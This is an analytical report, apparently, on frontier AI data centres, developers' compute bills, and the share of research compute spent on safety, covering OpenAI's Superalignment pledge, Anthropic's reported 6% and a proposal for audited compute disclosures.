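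Power is growing more slowly than compute. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If the trends to early 2025 continue, Pilz and colleagues project that the leading system in June 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. They expect power to be the main obstacle. The largest site now planned, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts of IT power in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Cooling brings the total to about 2.7 gigawatts, roughly what 300 megawatts in March 2025 would become by then if it doubled every year.

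### Four sites

Colossus 1 and 2 belong to xAI, now part of SpaceX. New Carlisle is the largest site in Project Rainier, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Abilene is the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's programme of very large data centres.

| | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 | New Carlisle | Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Memphis, Tennessee | Memphis, Tennessee | Indiana | Texas |
| Owner of the chips | xAI | xAI | Amazon | Oracle |
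| Users | Anthropic | xAI, Anthropic, Cursor | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Construction began | April 2024 | February 2025 | February 2024 | May 2024 |
| First major capacity running | August 2024 | October 2025 | June 2025 | September 2025 |
| IT power, November 2026 | 340 MW | 1,246 MW | 1,037 MW | 824 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 276,000 | 1,475,000 | 818,000 | 1,019,000 |
| Capital cost | $12.9 billion | about $47 billion | $39.3 billion | $31.2 billion |

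These are Epoch's estimates, except that the cost of Colossus 2 is its IT power multiplied by $38 billion per gigawatt. Epoch typically counts the cooling units visible in satellite images, estimates how much heat they can remove, and infers the power of the machines inside from that. It checks the results against permits and company statements. About 80% of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

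xAI built Colossus 1 unusually quickly because it converted an old Electrolux factory. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), the site had 100,000 H100-equivalents running less than five months after work began. By February 2025 it had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 of the similar H200s, and xAI added 30,000 newer B200s that July.

Colossus 2 took longer to start but is much larger. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) draws on SpaceX's stock-market filing, which describes a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors, a second of 110,000 GB300s, and an expansion of at least 220,000. To get power quickly, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi.

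At New Carlisle, Amazon uses its own Trainium2 chips. The first seven buildings held nearly 500,000 of them, equivalent in computing power to 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) projects that 14 more buildings will bring the site to 1,925 megawatts and its total cost to $72.9 billion by March 2028. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* that Rainier, which includes the New Carlisle site, covered three states and that Anthropic's Claude models were running on a million Trainium2 chips.

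Abilene has eight buildings, each with 103 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that the first two started up separately and the other six in pairs. Oracle told investors in September 2026 that it had delivered six buildings with a total of 618 megawatts, which matches Epoch's estimate. Epoch extrapolated the November date for the last two from how long an earlier building took (*OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, 2026).

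Abilene's newer chips provide more compute than New Carlisle's and use less power. Abilene's compute also costs about a third less by Epoch's figures, at $31,000 per H100-equivalent compared with $48,000 at New Carlisle. But the cost comparison is unreliable because Epoch applies the same cost per watt to every type of chip, and Amazon may well pay less for chips it designs itself than Oracle pays Nvidia.

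In late 2025, Epoch found that large sites took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of facility power. It expected five sites to reach a gigawatt between January and July 2026. Its later figures, with its usual allowance for cooling, imply that New Carlisle was about two months late, and Colossus 2 and Abilene about four. Colossus 2 still took less than 16 months. Meta's Prometheus in Ohio and Microsoft's Fairwater near Atlanta still appeared to be short of a gigawatt in late November. Much of a year's capital spending on new sites therefore pays for compute that only starts running a year or two later.

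### A cluster that changed hands

Quartz (2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Until then it had been one of the two main data centres of xAI, a direct competitor. Anthropic was to get access within the month, and satellite images from June showed no major changes at the site since February.

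The deal, together with part of Colossus 2, costs Anthropic up to $15 billion a year. By Epoch's model, a site the size of Colossus 1 would cost only about $2.9 billion a year to own (340 megawatts at $8.5 million each). Unless its part of Colossus 2 is very large, Anthropic is paying far more than owning would cost in order to get the compute immediately. Epoch also thinks the price may include a large premium.

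The transfer moved a large amount of compute from one developer to another without adding to the world's stock of chips or to capital expenditure. Who built a cluster, and why, is therefore a poor guide to its current use.

Planned capacity can also move from one company to another. OpenAI pulled out of a planned expansion next to its Abilene site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, and Epoch's data now list Microsoft as the expansion's owner and user.

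### How much compute the frontier developers use

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that five frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab) had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The estimate covers all the chips they had access to, whether owned or rented.

The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres. Epoch AI estimated that this capacity was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. Dividing OpenAI's reported compute bill by plausible rental prices gave a broadly similar number.

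Epoch concluded that Anthropic had at least 1 million H100-equivalents, based on an internal OpenAI memo about Anthropic's capacity and on what was known about New Carlisle. xAI had perhaps 600,000 to 700,000, mostly in the two Colossus sites. The three companies together probably had fewer than 4 million, or 20% to 30% of the world's operating compute, depending on how long new chips take to install. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which could raise that share by up to 5 percentage points.

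Google and Meta are harder to assess because their AI labs share chips with the rest of the company. Google has said about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but that half includes business customers' use of Gemini models. Outside estimates for Meta in mid-2025 split its compute about equally between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Epoch assumed each lab used roughly half of its parent company's chips. Since the two companies owned about a third of the world's AI compute, this adds about 15 percentage points to the AI labs' share of it.

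The total is therefore between 35% and 50%, and "less than half" is only just true at the top of the range. A slightly larger share for the labs at Google and Meta could push the total above half, which is quite possible because Meta was moving more of its compute to frontier AI in late 2025. Epoch calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data, but they still rule out nearly all AI chips serving the frontier developers. The other chips run smaller companies' models, freely downloadable models, recommendation systems, and AI for video or biology, among other things.

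The share is probably rising. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's tripled. As an illustration, Epoch supposed that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute and kept growing at those relative rates. Their share after t years would be

20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

which doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in five. After that, they could grow no faster than the world's supply of chips. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, even with better chips.

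## What OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers pay for compute

OpenAI reportedly paid about $16 billion for compute in 2025 and planned to pay about $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic paid $7.3 billion in 2025, and more than that in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's figures come from its stock-market prospectus. OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus, so its figures come from news reports, investor documents and testimony. Google and Meta do not publish how much their AI labs spend on compute.

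### OpenAI's data centres and its bill

ServerNews' *Мощность ИИ ЦОД OpenAI утроилась в 2025 году, достигнув 1,9 ГВт* reports that in January 2026 OpenAI disclosed its data centres' power capacity at the end of each of the previous three years, along with its annualised revenue (its current rate of income scaled up to a full year).

| OpenAI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power capacity at year end | 0.2 GW | 0.6 GW | 1.9 GW | – |
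| H100-equivalents at year end | 100,000 | 400,000 | 1.7 million | – |
| Annualised revenue | $2 billion | $6 billion | $20 billion | – |
| Compute bill for the year | – | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | about $50 billion (planned) |

Epoch AI calculated the chip numbers from OpenAI's power figures, assuming that OpenAI was quoting IT power, as the industry usually does. If OpenAI meant total facility power, the true chip numbers could be up to 30% lower.

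OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $10 billion per gigawatt in all three years. OpenAI attributes this to expanding its data centres in line with demand. The ratio would also have stayed constant if customers had been waiting for capacity, since revenue could then grow only as fast as the data centres did.

The reported $16.3 billion compute bill is roughly consistent with OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and it paid close to half of those costs to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. The compute bill equals 48% of total costs, but the comparison is approximate because OpenAI also rented from other cloud companies and may have paid Microsoft for things other than compute.

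OpenAI's compute bill, divided by the average of its capacity at the start and end of the year, was about $17 billion per gigawatt in 2024 and $13 billion in 2025. In Epoch's model of a hyperscaler's data centre, owning and running a gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year. Some of the gap is the cloud companies' profit. The rest is hard to account for, because OpenAI's capacity probably did not grow evenly through the year and much of it was older chips.

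Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is three times the 2025 bill. The amount is plausible because outside forecasters expected OpenAI to have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026. Average capacity for the year would then be 3.5 to 4 gigawatts, and each gigawatt would cost $13 billion to $14 billion, about the same as in 2025.

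The final compute bill may be higher. OpenAI's spending accelerated sharply in the second half of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The $45 billion is the amount by which OpenAI expects its total spending to exceed the cash it takes in, so it doesn't measure compute spending directly. But compute is OpenAI's largest known cost, and a burn well above forecast suggests that it is paying for more compute than Brockman expected.

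OpenAI announced in 2026 that it had reached 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States, years ahead of its 2029 target. That total includes capacity it has only contracted for, including 3 gigawatts it contracted for in the previous 90 days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. The 1.9 gigawatts for 2025 were in use, so the two figures do not show a fivefold increase.

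### Anthropic's bill, quarter by quarter

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is a much firmer source for what the company pays for compute. Anthropic filed the prospectus on 26 October and amended it a week later to add third-quarter figures.

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). The 2024 bill was therefore about $2.4 billion. Revenue grew twelvefold over the same period, to nearly $4.6 billion. Compute cost Anthropic roughly six times its revenue in 2024 and 1.6 times its revenue in 2025.

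Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, compared with $2.33 billion, or 201%, a year earlier, according to The Indian Express (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 it spent $18.8 billion against revenue of $33.2 billion, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

News coverage of the prospectus gives mostly half-year and nine-month totals. Combining them with the growth rates in Hindustan Times and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and with the revenue per dollar of compute that Tom's Hardware took from the filing, gives a figure for each quarter:

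| Anthropic | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.9 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | $1.4 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | $2.1 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.68 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.9 billion | $2.0 billion | $0.70 |
| Q1 2026 | $3.4 billion | $4.7 billion | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion | $2.08 |
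| Q3 2026 | $9.9 billion | $17.0 billion | $1.72 |

Quarterly compute costs grew about tenfold in 18 months. Revenue grew faster until the third quarter of 2026, when compute costs rose 77% from the previous quarter and revenue rose 47%.

The main reason was that Anthropic ran short of capacity and bought more at short notice. It spent $5 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments, which it described as significantly more expensive than its multi-year contracts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). The two Colossus sites may account for most of this spending. Anthropic was paying xAI $1.25 billion a month for capacity there, or $3.75 billion a quarter, and either side can cancel at 90 days' notice from early 2027. Because of these higher prices, spending grew faster than compute, so Anthropic's compute probably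 grew by much less than 77% from the second quarter to the third.

If the fourth quarter matches the third, Anthropic's bill for 2026 will be about $29 billion, four times that of 2025. It will probably be higher, because Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute in the near term. On these figures, Anthropic's bill was about 36% of OpenAI's in 2024 and 45% in 2025, and could be close to 60% in 2026.

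An internal OpenAI memo estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, over 70% of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's bill for the year was less than half of OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's spending rose late in the year, as Epoch AI had suggested it might have. Its fourth-quarter bill was three times its first-quarter bill. Even at the fourth-quarter rate, Anthropic was paying only about $8.4 billion a year per gigawatt, far less than OpenAI. Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which Anthropic uses heavily, are relatively cheap for the power they draw. The memo's estimate may also be too high, since it is one company's guess about a rival.

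Almost all of this spending is rent. Anthropic's own capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was $482 million, about a twentieth of its compute bill (OnlyCFO, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1*). Its commitments for later years total about $895 billion, and OpenAI's long-term projection is $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

### Serving customers and doing research

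Anthropic's accounts give the total compute bill and the cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimated the rest.

| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 | Filed |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 | Filed (cost of revenue) |
| Free access to Claude | at most 0.12 | at most 0.64 | Estimate |
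| Training, research and internal use | at least 1.20 | at least 5.93 | Estimate |

The last row is the total minus the other two. It is a minimum because the calculation uses the highest estimate for free access and counts the whole cost of revenue as compute, although some of that cost is presumably for other things, such as customer support.

Research accounted for at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, up from about 51% a year earlier. Spending on research compute grew nearly fivefold over that year, while the cost of serving paying customers grew 2.3-fold. One per cent of Anthropic's research compute, a useful unit for judging safety budgets, cost about $59 million in the first half of 2026, up from $12 million a year earlier.

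Revenue rose fourteenfold in the same period, so Anthropic was earning far more from each dollar it spent on serving. This was partly because serving had become cheaper and partly because chips were scarce. Anthropic had more demand than it could meet and could not have spent much more on serving without taking chips from research. Paying customers brought in almost $7 for each dollar spent serving them, but Anthropic put about two and a half times as much compute into research as into serving them.

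This was less of a sacrifice than it looks, because Anthropic's revenue depends on new models. OnlyCFO notes that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic counts the cost of developing models as research and development rather than as a cost of revenue, which makes its business look more profitable. In the first half of the year, it kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving its models. OnlyCFO calculated that moving 50% of research and development into the cost of revenue would reduce this to about 55 cents. That percentage is arbitrary, as OnlyCFO acknowledges, but some of Anthropic's research spending is clearly a running cost in practice, since a developer that stopped training new models would save money at first but then probably lose customers to rivals with better ones.

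The OnlyCFO calculation also implies that Anthropic's total research and development cost was about $9.7 billion in the half-year. Compute made up at least 61% of that, and staff pay presumably made up much of the rest.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent roughly $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to inference. OpenAI's inference costs quadrupled in 2025, and its adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of providing its services, fell from 40% to 33%, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026).

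These numbers give two estimates of inference spending in 2025. The first is four times $2 billion, or $8 billion. The second comes from a 33% margin on revenue of $13.07 billion, which leaves costs of about $8.8 billion, presumably nearly all for compute. Subtracting either estimate from the $16.3 billion total leaves $7.5 billion to $8.3 billion for research, about half the total, compared with about 70% in 2024.

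| Estimated research share of the compute bill | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024 and 2025) | about 70% | 46–51% |
| Anthropic (first halves of 2025 and 2026) | at least 51% | at least 66% |

OpenAI's research compute grew by 50% to 65% in 2025, but its total bill grew by 140%. A likely reason for the difference between the companies is ChatGPT's very large number of free users, who need inference but bring in little money. The estimates for OpenAI are rough and the periods do not match, but they are good enough to show that a developer's total bill can be a poor guide to growth in its research.

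### Experiments and final training runs

The final training runs of released models use only a minority of developers' research compute. In Epoch's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending, most of the $5 billion for research and development compute went to experiments and other research, including failed runs and models that OpenAI never released.

Small experiments add up because labs run so many of them. Researchers usually test a new method on small models first and use the results to predict how it will work at full size. A lab that tests 200 ideas, each with 1% of the compute of the final run, spends twice as much on the tests as on the final run, even if it makes no expensive mistakes.

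The 2025 and 2026 accounts do not update this breakdown. Anthropic's "at least $5.93 billion" combines compute for experiments, final training runs and the models its own staff use. Staff use has probably grown quickly, since Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Financial Express. Some of the growth in research compute may therefore come from automating programming rather than from larger training runs.

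The best-known estimate of what a single training run costs is more than two years old. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They put the cost of GPT-4's run at about $40 million, counting electricity and the hardware value the run used up. If the trend continued, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

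Growth since then may have been faster. The compute in the largest language-model training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year, Epoch AI noted in May 2026, although there is little data on the leading companies' models after early 2025. With chips becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, that rate implies:

cost growth = compute growth ÷ improvement in compute per dollar = 4 ÷ 1.3 to 5 ÷ 1.3 = 3.1 to 3.8 times a year

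Growth from $40 million for GPT-4 in 2022 would put the largest training runs at about $1.3 billion in 2026 at the older rate, and $3.7 billion to $8.3 billion at the faster one. Nobody outside the companies knows where in that range the largest runs now fall. Even $8.3 billion is about a sixth of the $50 billion that Brockman expected OpenAI to spend on compute in 2026. Delaying one large training run would leave most of a developer's compute bill unchanged, especially if the company used the idle chips for experiments or customers.

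### xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

xAI owns most of the chips it uses, so much of its spending appears as capital expenditure and depreciation at its parent company, SpaceX, instead of as rent. It also earns money from compute. The $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic agreed to pay first became public through a SpaceX filing, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

Anthropic's rent may cover the full cost of both Colossus sites, including the part that xAI uses itself. At $8.5 billion per gigawatt, owning and running their roughly 1.6 gigawatts would cost about $13.5 billion a year, less than Anthropic's original rent of $15 billion. This excludes xAI's smaller sites in Portland and Georgia and any extra cost of the gas turbines.

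The rent is also due to rise to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that SpaceX expects to do so in December 2026. The Colossus sites had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and more than three times as many in November 2026, but much of the increase has gone to a competitor.

Google and Meta report capital expenditure for the whole company and do not disclose how much compute their AI labs use or what it costs. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind's models use slightly less than half of Google's total compute, because Google's other internal products probably need more compute than cloud customers' use of Gemini.

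DeepMind would have needed a lower share of Google's compute, 43%, to match OpenAI, so it quite possibly had more compute than OpenAI. At the end of 2025, Google had around 4 million H100-equivalents in operation, assuming that new chips took three months to install, and OpenAI had 1.7 million.

Meta's lab probably had less compute than OpenAI. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and the lab would have needed nearly three-quarters of them to match OpenAI. The lab competed for chips with Meta's recommendation systems, which the company credits with much of the recent growth in the time people spend on Facebook and Instagram. In late 2025 Meta began renting extra compute from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute", but Meta has not disclosed how much that is.

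## The share of compute that goes to safety inside AI companies

The two best-known figures for safety's share of a developer's compute come from OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of a fixed amount of compute to safety. In 2026, Anthropic published a measurement showing that safety work had used 6% of its research compute in one week.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team had four years to find a way to control AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of compute.

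In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. "To date" meant July 2023, so the promised amount would not increase as the company grew.

Suppose OpenAI's compute was 100 units in the first year and tripled every year after that. OpenAI promised 20 units in each of the four years on a generous reading, or 20 units in total (5 a year) on a stricter one.

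| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute, in units | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| Safety share at 20 units a year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Safety share at 5 units a year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Tripling is a cautious assumption. The world's AI chip capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Mreža's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, and Epoch AI found that OpenAI's share of it was rising.

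Epoch estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023. If OpenAI had secured that many by July of that year, the pledge amounted to 20,000 H100-equivalents, which is roughly 5% of what Epoch estimates it had at the end of 2024 and 1.2% of what it had at the end of 2025. "Secured" may also cover chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, but even if that made the base three times as large, the pledge would be only about 3.5% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025.

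Alignment work by other teams could also count towards the 20%, because the announcement called the new Superalignment team OpenAI's main bet but expected many other teams to contribute. Work on the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT was in addition to the 20%.

### What the team received

Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune that OpenAI never kept its promise to give the team 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023. About six people familiar with its work told him that the team never received close to that amount.

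The Superalignment team got its compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between revisions, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. Neither responded to Fortune.

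According to one of Kahn's sources, OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% for the first three years with most of the compute coming in the fourth.

The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

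All of these people spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. But Leike made a similar complaint under his own name when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OODA Loop carried another account from a team member, who said OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. That person may have been one of Kahn's sources.

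According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later found that the team got only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. That is at most a tenth of what the team would have received at 20% a year, and less than half of what it would have received at 5%. It fits only the reading of the pledge that left most of the compute for the fourth year.

Sutskever and Leike left in the same week of May 2024, ten months after the announcement. OpenAI then told the team's remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would merge the team into its broader research. The team had published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that a lack of compute had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

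OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already replied to Leike in public, thanking him and writing that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theories about how to make future models safe. In the passages Kahn quotes, they did not dispute the shortage or give a figure for safety compute.

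The four years end in July 2027. Because the pledge covered alignment research by any team, OpenAI could in principle still meet it. The 20,000 H100-equivalents in the example above would now be a small part of its capacity. But OpenAI has published no running total, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the promised compute it has delivered since 2024. Altman told the New Yorker that the company would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", a much vaguer commitment than the 2023 pledge.

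### Anthropic's 6%

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic reported that safety work had used about 6% of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July. Infobae gives alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of what counted as safety.

The 6% excludes the compute used to serve customers. Research accounted for about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If it accounted for the same share of compute in July, safety research used about 4% of Anthropic's total compute. The filters that check customers' requests for misuse presumably run alongside customer inference, so the 6% would exclude them too.

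Anthropic calls the figure conservative because it counts work split evenly between safety and capabilities as capability work. The figure also leaves out staff time, which some safety research mainly depends on.

A simple model of AI research shows how much this can matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

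progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

In this model, a team that loses half its compute but keeps all its staff makes 73% as much progress (0.5^0.45 = 0.73). The equation describes AI software research in general, so a safety team would lose less progress than this if safety research needs less compute. A lab that gives safety 6% of its research compute may therefore get more than 6% of its research progress from safety teams, provided they have enough people.

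Anthropic still has a practical reason to measure compute, which it describes as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). An auditor can count chips and the hours they run more easily than good ideas. Anthropic calculated the 6% itself, but it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations enough access to monitor such figures. It also expects the numbers to change if AI companies agree to slow down together.

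News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni, Business Today and Infobae all describe it as safety's share of the compute used for research that AI agents carried out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that AI-driven research made up 12% of all research compute. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that between 6% and 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

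Soni's version is the most likely, because two other outlets agree with it and it is consistent with Ghaffary's range. No other outlet shares EconoTimes's reading, which was published more than five weeks after the announcement. "Safety monitoring" also seems too narrow, since Anthropic's count included alignment and interpretability research. But the meaning of the 12% remains unclear.

If Soni's version is right, AI-run research used at most half of Anthropic's research compute, because 12% of one half is already 6% of the whole. If it used a quarter, safety's share of the other three-quarters was 4%:

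0.25 × 12% + 0.75 × 4% = 6%

Safety would then have made up a larger share of the agents' work than of everything else, perhaps because people still direct the largest training runs, which use a lot of compute and mostly count as capability work.

### What 6% is worth in dollars

Anthropic has not said what its safety compute costs. Training, research and internal use of its models cost an estimated $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026, so a rough conversion is:

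$5.93 billion × 0.06 = $0.36 billion

The weakest assumption is that one week can represent six months. The week fell outside those six months, which ended on 30 June. Safety's share of compute can also change a lot from week to week without any change in safety work. Suppose a lab uses 6 units of compute a week for safety and 94 for other research. If it then starts a training run that needs another 60 units a week, safety's share drops from 6% to 3.8%, even though safety work still uses 6 units. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic had a large training run under way in mid-July.

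If the average share for the half-year was really 3%, the amount would be $0.18 billion. At 9% it would be $0.53 billion.

The conversion also assumes that Anthropic's "research and development compute" covers the same activities as the $5.93 billion, which is probably not quite true. The $5.93 billion is a minimum, and it includes all internal use of Claude. If much of that use is unrelated to AI research, such as work by lawyers and sales staff, the conversion gives too high a figure for safety.

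Finally, the conversion assumes that every unit of compute costs the same, but Anthropic uses several types of chips at very different prices. If its safety teams mostly used older or cheaper chips, as OpenAI's team reportedly did, their compute cost less than $0.36 billion.

The week in which the 6% was measured fell in the third quarter, when Anthropic's total compute bill was $9.9 billion. If two-thirds of that again went to research, 6% of the research part would be about $0.40 billion, more than the estimate for the previous six months. Some of the increase would reflect the high price of short-term capacity.

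Anthropic was therefore probably spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on compute for safety research, and possibly more than a billion by the third quarter. These figures exclude spending on salaries, security and misuse filters.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

None of the other four large frontier developers has published a comparable figure.

OpenAI comes closest to discussing the share of its compute that goes to safety. It argues that companies like itself are in a unique position to do alignment research that needs a lot of compute. It told the Los Angeles Times that it invests "heavily" in safety research, but gave no amount or share (*A safety report card ranks AI company efforts to protect humanity*, 2025).

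Secrecy about its models does not fully explain why OpenAI has not published the share of its compute that goes to safety. In November 2026 the company released a history of its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the data would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. A single percentage for safety research would presumably reveal less. The perplexity data helps outsiders follow the models' growing capabilities, but it does not show how OpenAI divides its compute.

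Google DeepMind told the Los Angeles Times that it continues to innovate on safety "at pace with capabilities". It gave no figures for safety or capabilities to support what sounds like a claim of proportional growth. Outsiders would find it hard to estimate the share of its compute that goes to safety, because even its total compute is uncertain.

The main evidence on Meta and xAI comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and grades companies using public documents and their survey answers. In December 2025 it concluded that the two companies had "not presented evidence that they invest more than minimally in safety research". They may have spent more than they disclosed, so this does not show that their safety share was low.

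OpenAI and DeepMind could spend a higher or lower share of their compute on safety than Anthropic does. Anthropic's 6% can't be used as an industry average, because a company that expected to compare badly would have less reason to publish its share.

### A proposal for regular disclosures

In November 2026, two proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and research group, called for AI companies to publish how they use their compute and let outsiders check the figures. Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) made the general case, and Dean and Larsen worked out a method a week later.

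Both proposals are mainly about slowing AI development. Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI research depends on knowing where the compute goes. For example, if a rule barred a company from using a new model for research until the model had passed certain tests, an auditor would need to know that the company was not running it on machines outside the audit. A regular record of compute use would also show how much goes to safety.

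The first of the four steps in Dean and Larsen's method is for the company to log every job that runs on its chips. An entry for a research job would include the chip type, number of hours, owner, code and data. For inference, the log would also record the model and whether the results later feed into training.

Next, the company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs into categories. AI models would do part of the sorting and people would do the rest. The company would also estimate how much compute stood idle, including spare machines and new ones not yet in use.

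In the third step, the company would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks. The disclosure would explain the method, estimate the error, and describe about 30 research projects from outside the capabilities category. The company would choose these projects at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Finally, an independent auditor would check the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with invented numbers:

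| Use of compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Serving customers, not reused for training | 19% |
| Serving customers, later used for training | 2% |
| Misuse filters | 4% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Capabilities research includes experiments with algorithms and data, training more capable models, and the internal inference that supports this work. "Other research", which includes much safety research, does little or nothing to make models more capable.

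In this example, other research is 4 ÷ (64 + 4), or 5.9%, of all research compute, almost the same as Anthropic's 6%. But Dean and Larsen use a stricter rule for mixed projects, so Anthropic's safety share would probably be below 6% under that rule.

Fortnightly reports would largely solve the problem of relying on a single week. With 26 reports a year, readers could see safety's share fall during a large training run and recover afterwards, and compare one year's average with the next. Anthropic has said it will publish its measurements regularly, so it may produce such a series without the full proposal.

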